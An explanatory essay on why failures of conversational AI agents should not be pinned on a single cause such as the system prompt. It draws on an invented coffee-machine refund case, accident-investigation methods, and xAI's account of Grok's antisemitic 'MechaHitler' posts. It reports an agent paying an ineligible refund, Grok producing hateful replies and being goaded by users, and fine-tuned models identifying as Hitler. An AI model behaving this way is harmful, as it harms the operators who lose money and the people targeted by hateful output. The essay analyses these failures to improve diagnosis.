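# Limits of single-cause diagnosis for failures of conversational AI agents

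## What a conversational agent is and how its failures get blamed on the prompt

A conversational agent is a software system in which a language model talks with a user over several turns and can call tools, such as an order lookup or a refund function. Companies use these agents for customer support, billing disputes and onboarding. The agents sometimes fail by skipping a required check, promising something the company does not offer, or paying out money they should have kept. When this happens, the team that runs the agent often blames one flaw, usually a line in the agent's written instructions, and rewrites that line. A single-cause diagnosis attributes a failure to one flaw and directs the repair at that flaw alone.

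Some single-cause diagnoses are correct. If the instructions contain the wrong name for a tool, the agent's call to that tool fails, and correcting the name may be enough. Other failures happen only when several things go wrong together, and a team that stops after finding one leaves the rest unfixed. To tell which kind of failure it is dealing with, a team needs to know what the agent consists of and how one reply leads to the next.

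### The parts of an agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three core components: a model, tools and instructions. A working support agent also has a message history, some checks on its tools, and a user. Any of the six can contribute to a failure.

The language model takes in text and produces either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. Before every reply, it reads the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite that simulates customer service, the system prompt is a few lines of general instructions followed by the company's policy. Those lines instruct the model to try to be helpful and to always follow the policy, and most support prompts have a similar tension between the two.

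Some tools, such as an order lookup, only fetch data, while others, such as a refund function, act on the world. A company can correct a wrong message more easily than it can recover a wrong payment, so OpenAI advises operators to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change records, whether anyone can reverse its effects, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a pause for a check or a handover to a human. OpenAI gives large refunds as an example of an action that needs human oversight. Finally, the user's messages are also input to the agent, and they often contain claims that it cannot verify.

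The message history ties these parts together. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the interface is stateless by default: it keeps no memory between requests. The developer's program therefore sends the whole conversation every time. When a reply comes back, the program adds it to the history unchanged, adds the user's next message, and sends everything again. (A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side.)

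More formally, let P be the system prompt and H the history so far. The model draws its next output from a probability distribution that depends on P and H. The program appends that output to H, together with whatever the tool or the user sends back, and the model draws again from a distribution that depends on P and the longer H. Every draw is therefore conditioned on the prompt and on any earlier mistakes. For example, if an agent has told a customer something false, that statement is part of the model's input when it generates the next output.

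*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which one flawed piece of reasoning can affect everything after it. The paper notes that in a long run, a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50. An investigator therefore needs the trajectory, the full ordered record of a run's prompt, messages, tool calls, tool results and outcome. A turn is one message from the user or the agent, and a step is any single action, including a tool call.

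### An invented refund case

In this invented case, a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer's $240 coffee machine arrived 41 days ago, so she does not qualify for a refund. She writes to the shop's support agent anyway, and the conversation has eight steps, six of which are turns.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Asks to return a coffee machine and get her money back |
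| 2 | Agent | Asks for the order number and how long she has had the machine |
| 3 | Customer | Gives the number and writes that she has had it "about a month" |
| 4 | Agent | Calls the order lookup, which returns an out-of-date record: order in transit, no delivery date |
| 5 | Agent | Tells the customer that she is within the 30 days and qualifies for a full refund |
| 6 | Customer | Asks the agent to go ahead |
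| 7 | Agent | Calls the refund tool for $240, and the tool pays at once |
| 8 | Agent | Confirms the refund |

Five things in this invented case are candidates for blame:

1. The system prompt contains the line "When in doubt, favour the customer."
2. The order lookup returns an out-of-date record.
3. The agent tells the customer that she qualifies.
4. The agent then calls the refund tool for $240.
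5. The refund tool has no approval check.

A contributing factor is any condition or event that raised the chance of the failure or removed a defence against it. All five might fit this definition, but plausible explanations are easy to construct, and the table does not establish how much any of the five mattered. They also differ in kind. The prompt line and the missing check are conditions that predate the customer's first message. The promise at step 5 is an event, and by step 7 it is also part of the agent's input.

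*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), a diagnosis system from Amazon, looks for faults in system prompts, knowledge bases, tool descriptions and files of stored procedures. Of the 60 failed conversations in its synthetic test set, 24 involve out-of-date content and only 6 involve a gap in the system prompt. The researchers built the set themselves, so these proportions don't measure how often each fault occurs in practice, but they do show that engineers at a large operator are planning for much more than bad prompts.

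The model's own limited ability may also be a cause. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, is an unrelated study with the same acronym. It analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models and linked the failures to weaknesses in skills such as tracking the state of a task and following policy. In the invented case, a more attentive agent might have noticed that a customer cannot have owned a machine for a month while the order is still in transit. Failing to notice this would then have led to the promise at step 5.

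### Kinds of cause

Lawyers have long had to deal with harms that have several causes, and their vocabulary carries over well.

A but-for cause of a failure is something without which the failure would not have happened, all else unchanged. For example, if an agent quotes prices in the wrong currency because a tool description names the wrong one, and correcting the description fixes the quotes, the description was a but-for cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. The Court added that events often have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each lapse may be a but-for cause of the collision.

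Joint causes are two or more factors that produce a failure only in combination, so fixing any one of them prevents it. For example, an agent applies an expired discount because the customer's record still lists it and the prompt contains an instruction to apply every discount on the record.

An overdetermined failure has two or more causes, each sufficient alone, so fixing only one does not prevent the failure. For example, the prompt and a help-centre article might both wrongly state that gift cards are refundable, and either alone would mislead the agent. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates the idea with a firing squad: two bullets strike a man at the same moment, and either would have killed him, so neither was necessary.

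Neither bullet passes the but-for test, then, which is a problem for anyone who defines a cause by that test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold each culpable party liable when each act would have been enough on its own to cause the harm.

A team that tries one edit and looks at the result faces the same difficulty. A prompt edit fixes the expired discount case, but cleaning up the record would have fixed it too, so the success does not show that the prompt was the only cause. In the gift card case, a prompt edit changes nothing, and the team may wrongly conclude that the prompt was fine.

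Diagnosis is harder still because the same agent can behave differently on the same input. Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a real defect, chance, the environment or some interaction of these. Asking whether an agent's failure would have happened anyway therefore usually means asking how often it would have happened, which takes repeated replays of the conversation to answer.

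### Why the prompt attracts the blame

The prompt is the easiest part of an agent to read because it is in ordinary language. After a failure, a reader can nearly always find a sentence in it that seems to explain what went wrong. If an agent issues a wrong refund, for example, the instruction "When in doubt, favour the customer" looks like the cause, even though it seemed harmless the day before.

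The prompt is also easy to edit and under the team's control. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. In the survey, 79% of respondents who described their prompts wrote them by hand, some with a language model's help, and the interviewed teams preferred methods they could control, interpret and change quickly. The percentages are rough because the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and the data date from 2025, but the incentive to edit the prompt is easy to believe. A support team that cannot retrain the model, and would need another department to repair the order database, can still edit the prompt the same day.

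People make the same mistake with light switches. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, observe that we tend to think of the switch as the unique cause of the light, although the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. The switch is the last factor to act and often the only one anyone has to touch, while the wiring gets no attention until it fails. A system prompt is like the switch because it is the factor that the team changes, although it is hardly the last to act in a conversation.

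The factors a team varies also determine which causes it can find. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in certain strains of fowl, and only when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed, will blame the diet. A team that experiments only with the prompt is in the second farmer's position, because every difference it observes will come from the prompt.

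Some engineers have built this habit into software. Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe *PRISM*, a system from the chatbot vendor Yellow.ai, and call a correct prompt the main means operators have of making an agent reliable. PRISM runs simulated conversations against a draft prompt, and a language model judges whether each one passes. When a test fails, another model call receives the prompt and the failed transcripts and has to identify which section of the prompt is responsible. The same model then rewrites that section, and the cycle repeats until every test passes or ten rounds are complete.

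Within that design, the diagnosed cause is always a section of the prompt. The simulator replaces real tool results with prepared ones, and its designers state that it tests the logic of the prompt and not the tools. It would therefore never identify a live order lookup that returns old records as the cause of a failure. PRISM's headline result, 99% production reliability across 35 agents over three weeks, is the share of daily test runs without a failure, and those tests use the same prepared tool results. The result is good evidence that the prompts kept passing their tests, but much weaker evidence about what happened to customers.

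*Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a similar slant. Its analysis instructions tell a model to read each failed trajectory in order, identify the guidance missing from the system prompt for every unfinished part of the task, and propose text to add. *RESKILL* (2026) is more careful. Its diagnosis template requires several distinct explanations, each with evidence from the trajectory, and forbids proposing a repair at that stage. But each explanation must also indicate which part of the agent's reusable instructions it affects, so the search still favours explanations that involve written guidance.

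People also blame the prompt because editing it often works, at least on the conversation that led to the complaint. Suppose the shop in the invented case adds the line "Never promise a refund without a confirmed delivery date" and runs the conversation again. The agent may well decline to promise the refund, and the team closes the ticket. But the old prompt may have been the whole problem or one of several joint causes, or the agent may have produced a better reply by chance. The lookup still returns old records, and the refund tool still issues refunds without approval.

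### Three claims about the prompt

"It was the prompt" can mean that the prompt contributed to the failure, that it was the only cause, or that editing it is the best fix. People switch between these claims within a single meeting, but each needs its own evidence.

A team can show that the prompt contributed to a failure by changing only the prompt and finding that the failure becomes clearly rarer over many runs. To show that the prompt was the only cause, the team would also have to rule out the other candidates, which no number of successful prompt edits can do. Zhao and colleagues address this by splitting the diagnosis between two components. One names a single likely source of the failure, and the other treats that answer as a hypothesis and checks it against the prompt, the knowledge base and the tool descriptions. In their example, an out-of-date article may look like the cause when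 the system prompt should have told the agent to check how recent the article was.

The best repair for a failure need not be at the site of its cause, so finding the cause does not settle whether to edit the prompt. In PRISM, Chaitanya and Gundakaram report that agents drift over time, even when the prompt stays the same, because of random variation and undisclosed changes at the model provider. Their remedy is to patch the prompt, which may be sensible if the operator cannot change the provider's systems. Conversely, a prompt line can contribute to a failure that is better repaired by a check in code, because an instruction only makes a behavior more or less likely. For example, Anthropic warns developers that a system prompt instruction does not guarantee how a response will start, so their code should check.

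The best argument for a quick prompt edit is that it can do some good without a complete causal account. Rothman and Greenland argue that blocking one component cause of a disease prevents every case that depends on it, even if the other causes remain unknown. They are right, and their argument justifies many prompt edits, but it does not justify closing the investigation, because cases that do not depend on that component will continue. In the invented shop, a stricter prompt might stop wrong refunds that begin with a vague "about a month", but if an old record showed a confirmed but incorrect delivery date, the refund tool would still pay the $240.

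## What accident investigators found wrong with the single root cause

Investigators of factory, aircraft and hospital accidents have argued about single causes for decades, and many now advise against looking for one root cause. Some of their reasons apply to conversational agents better than others.

### From dominoes to the five whys

In the 1930s H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes. *The Myth of the Root Cause* (2025), a blog post hostile to the idea of a root cause, lists his five dominoes as social environment, fault of the person, unsafe act, accident and injury. Heinrich advised removing the middle one, the unsafe act, so that the last two stay standing. This works for simple systems. The post concedes that if a chain snaps and drops its load, the weak link was the root cause and replacing it solves the problem.

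The "5 whys" technique follows a single line of causes further back. Taiichi Ohno, who made it central to Toyota's production system, taught that asking why five times makes both the problem and its solution clear. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service later promoted it for investigating medical errors. Trainers often demonstrate it with a story about the deteriorating stone of the Washington Monument. The right-hand column of the table gives other answers an investigator could reasonably have pursued.

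| Question | Answer in the story | Other possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the stone deteriorating? | Cleaners use harsh chemicals on it | Acid rain, rising damp, frost, the choice of marble |
| Why do they use harsh chemicals? | Pigeon droppings cover the stone | Nobody has tried a gentler cleaner |
| Why are there so many pigeons? | They eat the monument's spiders | Ledges to roost on, food from visitors |
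| Why are there so many spiders? | They eat the midges | Sheltered corners for webs |
| Why are there so many midges? | The monument's lights come on first at night | Water nearby where midges breed |

The story's solution is to turn the lights on an hour later. Each time the investigator accepts an answer in the middle column, they stop considering the alternatives beside it. By the fifth question, they would have to go back four choices to consider acid rain.

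Joel Gross looked into the story and found that the building was the Lincoln Memorial, that pigeons were not an issue, and that the damage came from water. Cleaners had to wash the walls so often because midges, dazzled by the lights, flew into them at speed. Turning the lights on later reduced the midges by about 85%. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to photograph the monuments complained every day, and the old lighting hours were restored. An investigator could follow the five questions correctly without considering the purpose of the lights.

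Two careful teams can also arrive at different root causes. In the invented refund case, one team might trace the lost $240 from the refund call to the agent's promise, then to the customer's "about a month", then to the prompt line "When in doubt, favour the customer." Another might trace it to a tool that pays at once, then to the missing approval check, then to whoever decided that the agent didn't need one. Both chains are sound, and the technique gives neither team a reason to look for the other chain.

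A repair elsewhere in the chain of causes can work better than one at the root cause. Suppose a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient because the patient had no wristband, and the wristband was missing because a badly designed printer jammed. A better printer would help, but a device that releases a drug only after someone scans a wristband would prevent the error whatever happened to the printer.

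### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a range of tools for establishing how and why an incident happened and how to prevent similar ones. The 5 whys is one of those tools. A local team typically collects records and interviews, then writes an action plan. It has 60 days to finish in the UK and 45 in the US.

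Peerally and colleagues identify eight problems with the practice:

1. The name suggests that there is one root cause to find.
2. Local teams often lack training in investigation.
3. Deadlines and office politics lead teams to stop at a convenient cause.
4. The recommended remedies are often weak.
5. Staff seldom hear what the investigation found.
6. Hospitals study incidents one at a time, so they miss patterns.
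7. Nobody is clear about the place of blame.
8. Many people and firms contribute to a hazard, but none of them has the job of removing it.

Only the first of these is about the number of causes, and one of the paper's cases shows why that matters. A surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigators named two causes: more than one lens was in the room, and the double-check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's individual responsibility, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens.

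The investigators looked beyond a single cause, but the error still came back. Nearly everything in the plan to prevent it relied on people being more careful. Adding a line to a system prompt is a similar remedy, because it works only if the model follows it every time.

Politics can damage a root cause analysis more than flaws in the method do. *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses an anaesthetist who gave a transplant patient 30,000 units of a blood thinner instead of 3,000. The patient survived but lost the new kidney. An influential surgeon was furious, the hospital dismissed the anaesthetist, and the analysis dealt only with the anaesthetist. The hospital changed nothing to make the same slip less likely to happen again.

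Evidence from larger samples supports the same conclusion, but it is limited. Peerally and colleagues report an "endemic tendency" to settle for weaker administrative remedies such as reminders, but note that few studies have examined how well the remedies work. Estimates of the share of recommendations that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%. Peerally and Dixon-Woods cite a study of 302 root cause analyses over eight years, which found that similar events, such as surgeons leaving objects inside patients, recurred after hospitals had implemented the recommendations. This suggests that many of the remedies were inadequate, but it does not show that single-cause thinking was the reason. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to tell how many more events would have occurred without the remedies.

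In 2022, NHS England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework dropped the requirement to formally investigate every serious incident and let hospitals choose which incidents to study in depth, and how. Hospitals therefore have more freedom to study similar incidents together, as Peerally and colleagues had recommended, but the rule change is not evidence that patients are safer.

### The arguments against a single cause

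The most quoted argument comes from *How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook. Cook argues that hazardous systems build up layers of defence, so a catastrophe needs several small failures to coincide. Each failure is necessary (in legal terms, a but-for cause), but only the combination is sufficient. Cook concludes that naming one root cause has no technical basis and serves a social need for blame. The 2012 blog post *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* applies the argument to software outages. It adds some mundane reasons for wanting a single cause, including that engineers dislike discussing mistakes and that an outage can be too complicated to keep in one's head.

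Cook's text is an internal technical note of 18 short assertions without data, and Psych Safety points out that no journal formally published it. If every small failure was necessary, as Cook claims, then repairing any one of them would have prevented the accident, which seems to support the quick fix. Cook answers that the identical accident was unlikely to happen again, because a system's mix of hidden faults keeps changing. This is plausible for an operating theatre but much less so for a support agent, since the same prompt and tools may serve thousands of conversations and the same combination of faults can recur within hours. A single repair is therefore more useful to an agent's operator than Cook allows. His premise about layers of defence may also fail, since the refund tool in the invented case has no approval check and one bad decision is enough to lose the money.

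Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, argues that everyone who investigates accidents has some model of how accidents happen, and that what you look for is what you find. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) agrees that accident models influence both the data investigators collect and the factors they count as causes. The prompt-repair system PRISM is a clear example, because it always identifies a section of the prompt as the cause. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) adds that considerations other than the causes found also influence which remedies investigators recommend.

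Hollnagel's principle also applies to other critics of the single root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, warns against "root cause seduction" and says that accidents almost always involve operator error, flawed management decisions, design flaws and problems of safety culture. But if most organisations have these flaws most of the time, finding them after an accident is weak evidence that they caused it. An investigator also needs to know how often the same flaws are present when nothing goes wrong. The shop in the invented case could check how often its agent receives an out-of-date record and still handles the refund correctly.

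Sidney Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a new view, in which it is the starting point. He argues that hindsight makes the old view tempting, because people who know the outcome overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* treats "could have" and "should have" in an accident report as signs of this hindsight bias. The investigator's job is to explain why people's decisions made sense at the time.

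For a language model, that means looking at its input. A reader who knows that the coffee machine in the invented case arrived 41 days ago will find the agent's promise absurd. At step 5, however, the input included no delivery date, only the customer's phrase "about a month" and an instruction to favour her when in doubt. This reasoning can be used to excuse any mistake, though. Even without knowing the outcome, a careful reader could have noticed that the customer's message contradicted the order record. The shop can test this by showing colleagues the first four steps and asking what the agent should do next. If most of them spot the problem, it was noticeable without hindsight.

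In the most developed alternative, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues that safety is a matter of control and that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. A controller may be a person, a program or a management team. It acts on a process, receives feedback, and uses its process model, or current understanding of the process, to choose its next action. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the model no longer matches reality, and the controller can do harm even if no component breaks.

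Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once established this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, thought the start-up was too slow and added heat. The protective devices all worked as designed, but the pressure destroyed the reactor.

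An investigator looking for a broken part at Moerdijk would have found little to replace. The same is true of the invented refund, where the lookup returned the record it held and the refund tool paid when the agent called it. Leveson's theory suits agents well for this reason. Its weakness is that an analyst can describe almost any accident as inadequate control, so the test of the theory is whether it leads investigators to causes that other methods miss. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared her hazard analysis method with its older rivals.

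The critics disagree about what should replace the root cause. Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that there is no such thing as a root cause, but she also rejects Hollnagel's proposal to focus on what goes right, calling its terms too vague to be useful.

### CAST, step by step

Leveson turned her theory into an investigation method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory* summarises her handbook in five steps: assembling the basic information, modelling the control structure, analysing each component, looking for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommending changes.

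*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Davison, 2025) applies these steps to a real AI failure. A health system used a machine learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model predicted future insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of groups that use less care than they require. Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same score.

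Walsh and colleagues recommend changing the prediction target, which looks like a root cause here. They also found that administrators had no feedback on how the model performed in use. Doctors, who evaluated patients with middling scores, showed a bias similar to the model's, and a better target would not have corrected theirs.

The same five steps work on the refund case. All the findings about the shop below are invented, like the case itself.

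For the basic information, the analyst describes the loss, the hazard that made it possible, the rule that would have prevented it, and the events, without assigning blame. The loss is $240. The hazard is that the shop can refund an order without a confirmed delivery date. The rule is that the shop should refund an order only if a confirmed date puts it within 30 days. The events are the eight steps of the conversation.

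The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback they get. The agent controls refunds through the refund tool and gets feedback from the order lookup. Support managers direct the agent through the prompt, engineers decide what its tools permit, a database team maintains the order records, and finance staff see the refunds paid out.

**Each component.** The analyst records what each component was responsible for, what it did, and why this seemed reasonable. The MIT slides show how far this can lead, using Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The analysis lists no failures in the aircraft. The crew believed that they were on runway 22, but they were on runway 26, which was too short. Their chart did not match the taxi route, the airline had left a local notice out of their flight papers, and a single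 tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. For the invented shop, the result might look like this:

| Component | Responsibility | What it did | Why this seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund only eligible orders | Promised and paid without a delivery date | The input contained "about a month" and an instruction to favour the customer |
| Database team | Keep order records current | Supplied an old record with no sign of its age | They built the lookup for staff who could phone the courier |
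| Engineers | Prevent unauthorised payments | Left out an approval check | Human staff used to check eligibility before using the tool |
| Support managers | Put the returns policy into the prompt | Wrote "When in doubt, favour the customer" | They wanted fewer complaints about rude refusals |
| Finance staff | Notice wrongful payments | Never compared refunds with delivery dates | Their reports show only monthly totals |

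The analyst now examines the structure as a whole, looking for problems that no single row contains. The managers assumed the refund tool checked eligibility, while the engineers assumed the prompt did. When the shop handed refunds over to an agent, it kept a tool designed for people. Nobody who could change the prompt or the tool ever heard about a wrong refund.

Each recommendation gets an owner and a way to check whether it worked. For instance, the shop might ask finance to send support managers a weekly sample of refunds, and ask the database team to add a date to every record.

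The transcript shows only an old record and an instant payment. It does not show that the lookup's designers expected its users to have a telephone, or that two departments had each left the eligibility check to the other. The team has to ask people about these factors, because reading the conversation more closely would not reveal them.

However, CAST does not measure how much any factor mattered, so the table lists plausible explanations. CAST also takes a lot of work. A hospital root cause analysis already takes 20 to 90 person-hours, and CAST requires ideas that most investigators have never studied. That is far too much work for one $240 refund, but it may be reasonable if the shop suspects that the refund is one of hundreds.

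### What defenders of the root cause can reply

One complaint about lists of contributing factors is that they never end. The missing approval check can be traced to an engineer's decision, and that decision to a deadline, a budget and a competitor. A long list can also leave out an important factor. Leveson describes a fertilizer plant where an experienced team's conventional hazard review produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve to close. The omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

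In the MIT slides, the analyst adds a component only when it helps explain an inadequate control already on the list. This keeps the competitor out of most refund investigations, but a team still has to decide which of the remaining factors deserve money, and it still needs a rule for ending the inquiry.

A more serious objection is that a failure with twenty causes may end up with nobody responsible for it. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and note that some of those involved, such as equipment suppliers, are outside the hospital's control. They also think it wrong to leave out accountability when an investigation finds neglect or blatant misconduct. An operator could easily abuse this kind of explanation by telling a customer only that a wrongful charge arose from complex interactions.

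The best response is to separate responsibility for the harm from responsibility for the repairs. The shop owes its customers correct treatment however many factors contributed to a mistake, and each repair can have one named owner, which Henderson's summary of CAST recommends. This does not fully solve the problem when a cause lies with an outside supplier, such as the model provider. Peerally and colleagues observe that hospitals tend to take on such problems themselves, without the power to solve them. A team that patches its prompt to compensate for a supplier's fault does the same.

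Defenders are also right that some failures have one dominant cause. If the cause is a wrong tool name in the prompt, interviewing the finance department would waste time. Leveson herself accepted in 2004 that chain-of-events models work well for losses caused by physical component failures. Cook's claim that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" is too strong if it covers failures like these. It is more convincing for systems with several defences, where one fault rarely causes an accident by itself.

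The last reply is that good root cause analysis never required a single cause. This is largely true. The investigators of the wrong lens case named two causes, and Peerally and Dixon-Woods recommend frameworks that cover underlying conditions as well as the final slip. Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis a promising approach that has failed to live up to its potential in healthcare. The criticism therefore applies to the habit of stopping at the first adequate explanation, which a team can fall into whatever it calls its method.

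### Running the same agent again

Accident investigators can't rerun an accident with one factor changed, as agent operators usually can with a failure. Nobody could put the Comair crew back on the taxiway, with the same fatigue and beliefs, and give them a correct chart to see whether they would find runway 22. Investigators have to argue about what would have happened, and much of the dispute over root causes persists because neither side can run the experiment.

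An agent's operator can often rerun a failure. If the team saved the trajectory, it can restore the input from before step 5 and run the agent from there. It can delete the prompt line, or replace the old order record with a current one, and count how often the promise still appears. The first attempt doesn't influence the second, because the model has no memory of it. Hindsight also matters less, because the team can observe what the agent does with the input instead of judging what it should have done.

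The match is imperfect because the model's output varies by chance and its provider may have changed the model since the failure. Replay can also test only factors that affect the agent's input or tools. The shop in the invented case can test how an up-to-date order record would have changed the conversation, but it cannot rerun the months in which its managers and engineers each thought the other group had handled eligibility.

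## How xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic explained failures of their own products

In 2025 and 2026, three AI companies published explanations of failures that many of their users had noticed. xAI blamed one change to its code, OpenAI blamed the combined effect of several changes to a model's training, and Anthropic blamed three unrelated changes that overlapped.

Each company had a reputation to protect, and outsiders could not inspect most of the evidence. The failures also affected whole products, whereas most teams investigating an agent start from a single bad conversation.

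### xAI and Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about surnames. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into worse posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that it made some of the Nazi references without prompting.

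The first explanations came within a day. NPR pointed to a line that xAI had just added to Grok's published system prompt. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on 8 July. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users.

Late on 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation in a statement reproduced on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*. The company said that an update to code upstream of the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added a set of abandoned instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. xAI called the update the root cause and said it was independent of the underlying language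 model.

xAI did test instructions by removing them. It reported "multiple ablations and experiments", an ablation being a test that takes out one part of a system to see what changes. Of the eleven added instructions, it held three responsible:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
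- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread. This is plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is a question about baseball but does a great deal of harm when it is a neo-Nazi's rant. However, this explanation fits the replies that users provoked better than the unprompted ones.

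xAI published no numbers from these tests. Nobody outside the company can tell how often the bad replies appeared with and without each line, or whether the three lines were joint causes or each sufficient alone. The statement also leaves out the "politically incorrect" line in the published prompt. NPR dated that line to Sunday 6 July, while a programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) dated it to Monday, the day of the code update. Two suspect changes therefore arrived within about two days of each other, and timing alone cannot separate them.

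The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) reports that the published line soon returned in a revised prompt, which now also required empirical evidence for politically incorrect claims. Restoring the line could have tested whether it mattered, but xAI had meanwhile replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4.

There is better outside evidence that such lines influence Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The model's training seems to have limited the effect of the changes. The questions measured political slant,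 so the result does not show which line led to the praise of Hitler.

### Whether the model was involved

xAI's claim that the failure was independent of the model is true in a narrow sense, because the update did not alter the model. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jewish surnames. The model must have learned that material in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point to NPR: developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data, and the new instructions appeared to encourage Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, quoted by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, added that Grok's training data included posts from X.

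*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested other models, which researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples). With no system prompt, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. The line "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced it to zero. An ablation on these models would correctly identify "be funny" as a contributing factor, but the same line is harmless in most models, and these models had the problem without it. Nobody has shown that Grok had a similar disposition.

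xAI could have checked this by giving the eleven instructions and the same threads to an earlier Grok or another company's model. If those models had replied decently, the difference would have had to come from the model xAI was using. The company's statement reports no such comparison.

A few days later, xAI treated a related problem as partly a fault in the model. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". When asked what it thought about a controversial topic, it searched for Musk's opinions. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do so, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On 15 July xAI announced new prompt lines, quoted in Willison (2025), that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and barred it from trusting outside sources about its own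 identity. xAI had already promised, in a prompt note from 13 July, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

The surname problem also shows how one failure can contribute to another. The posts of 8 July became a meme, which turned up in search results that were then input to the next model. Deleting the old instructions did not remove the meme from those results.

### Grok before and after July 2025

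xAI had already blamed changes to the prompt twice that year. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek reports that an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

In May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In an explanation quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This was clearly a prompt failure, but it was also a failure of review. xAI admitted that the change had circumvented its review process and promised new checks on employees who edit the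 prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

Less than two months later, Grok again received the wrong instructions, this time through a code update, which a rule about employees editing the prompt might not have covered. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), dated 21 July, members of Congress described a pattern and asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place and whether its tests had shown any warning signs before the May and July updates.

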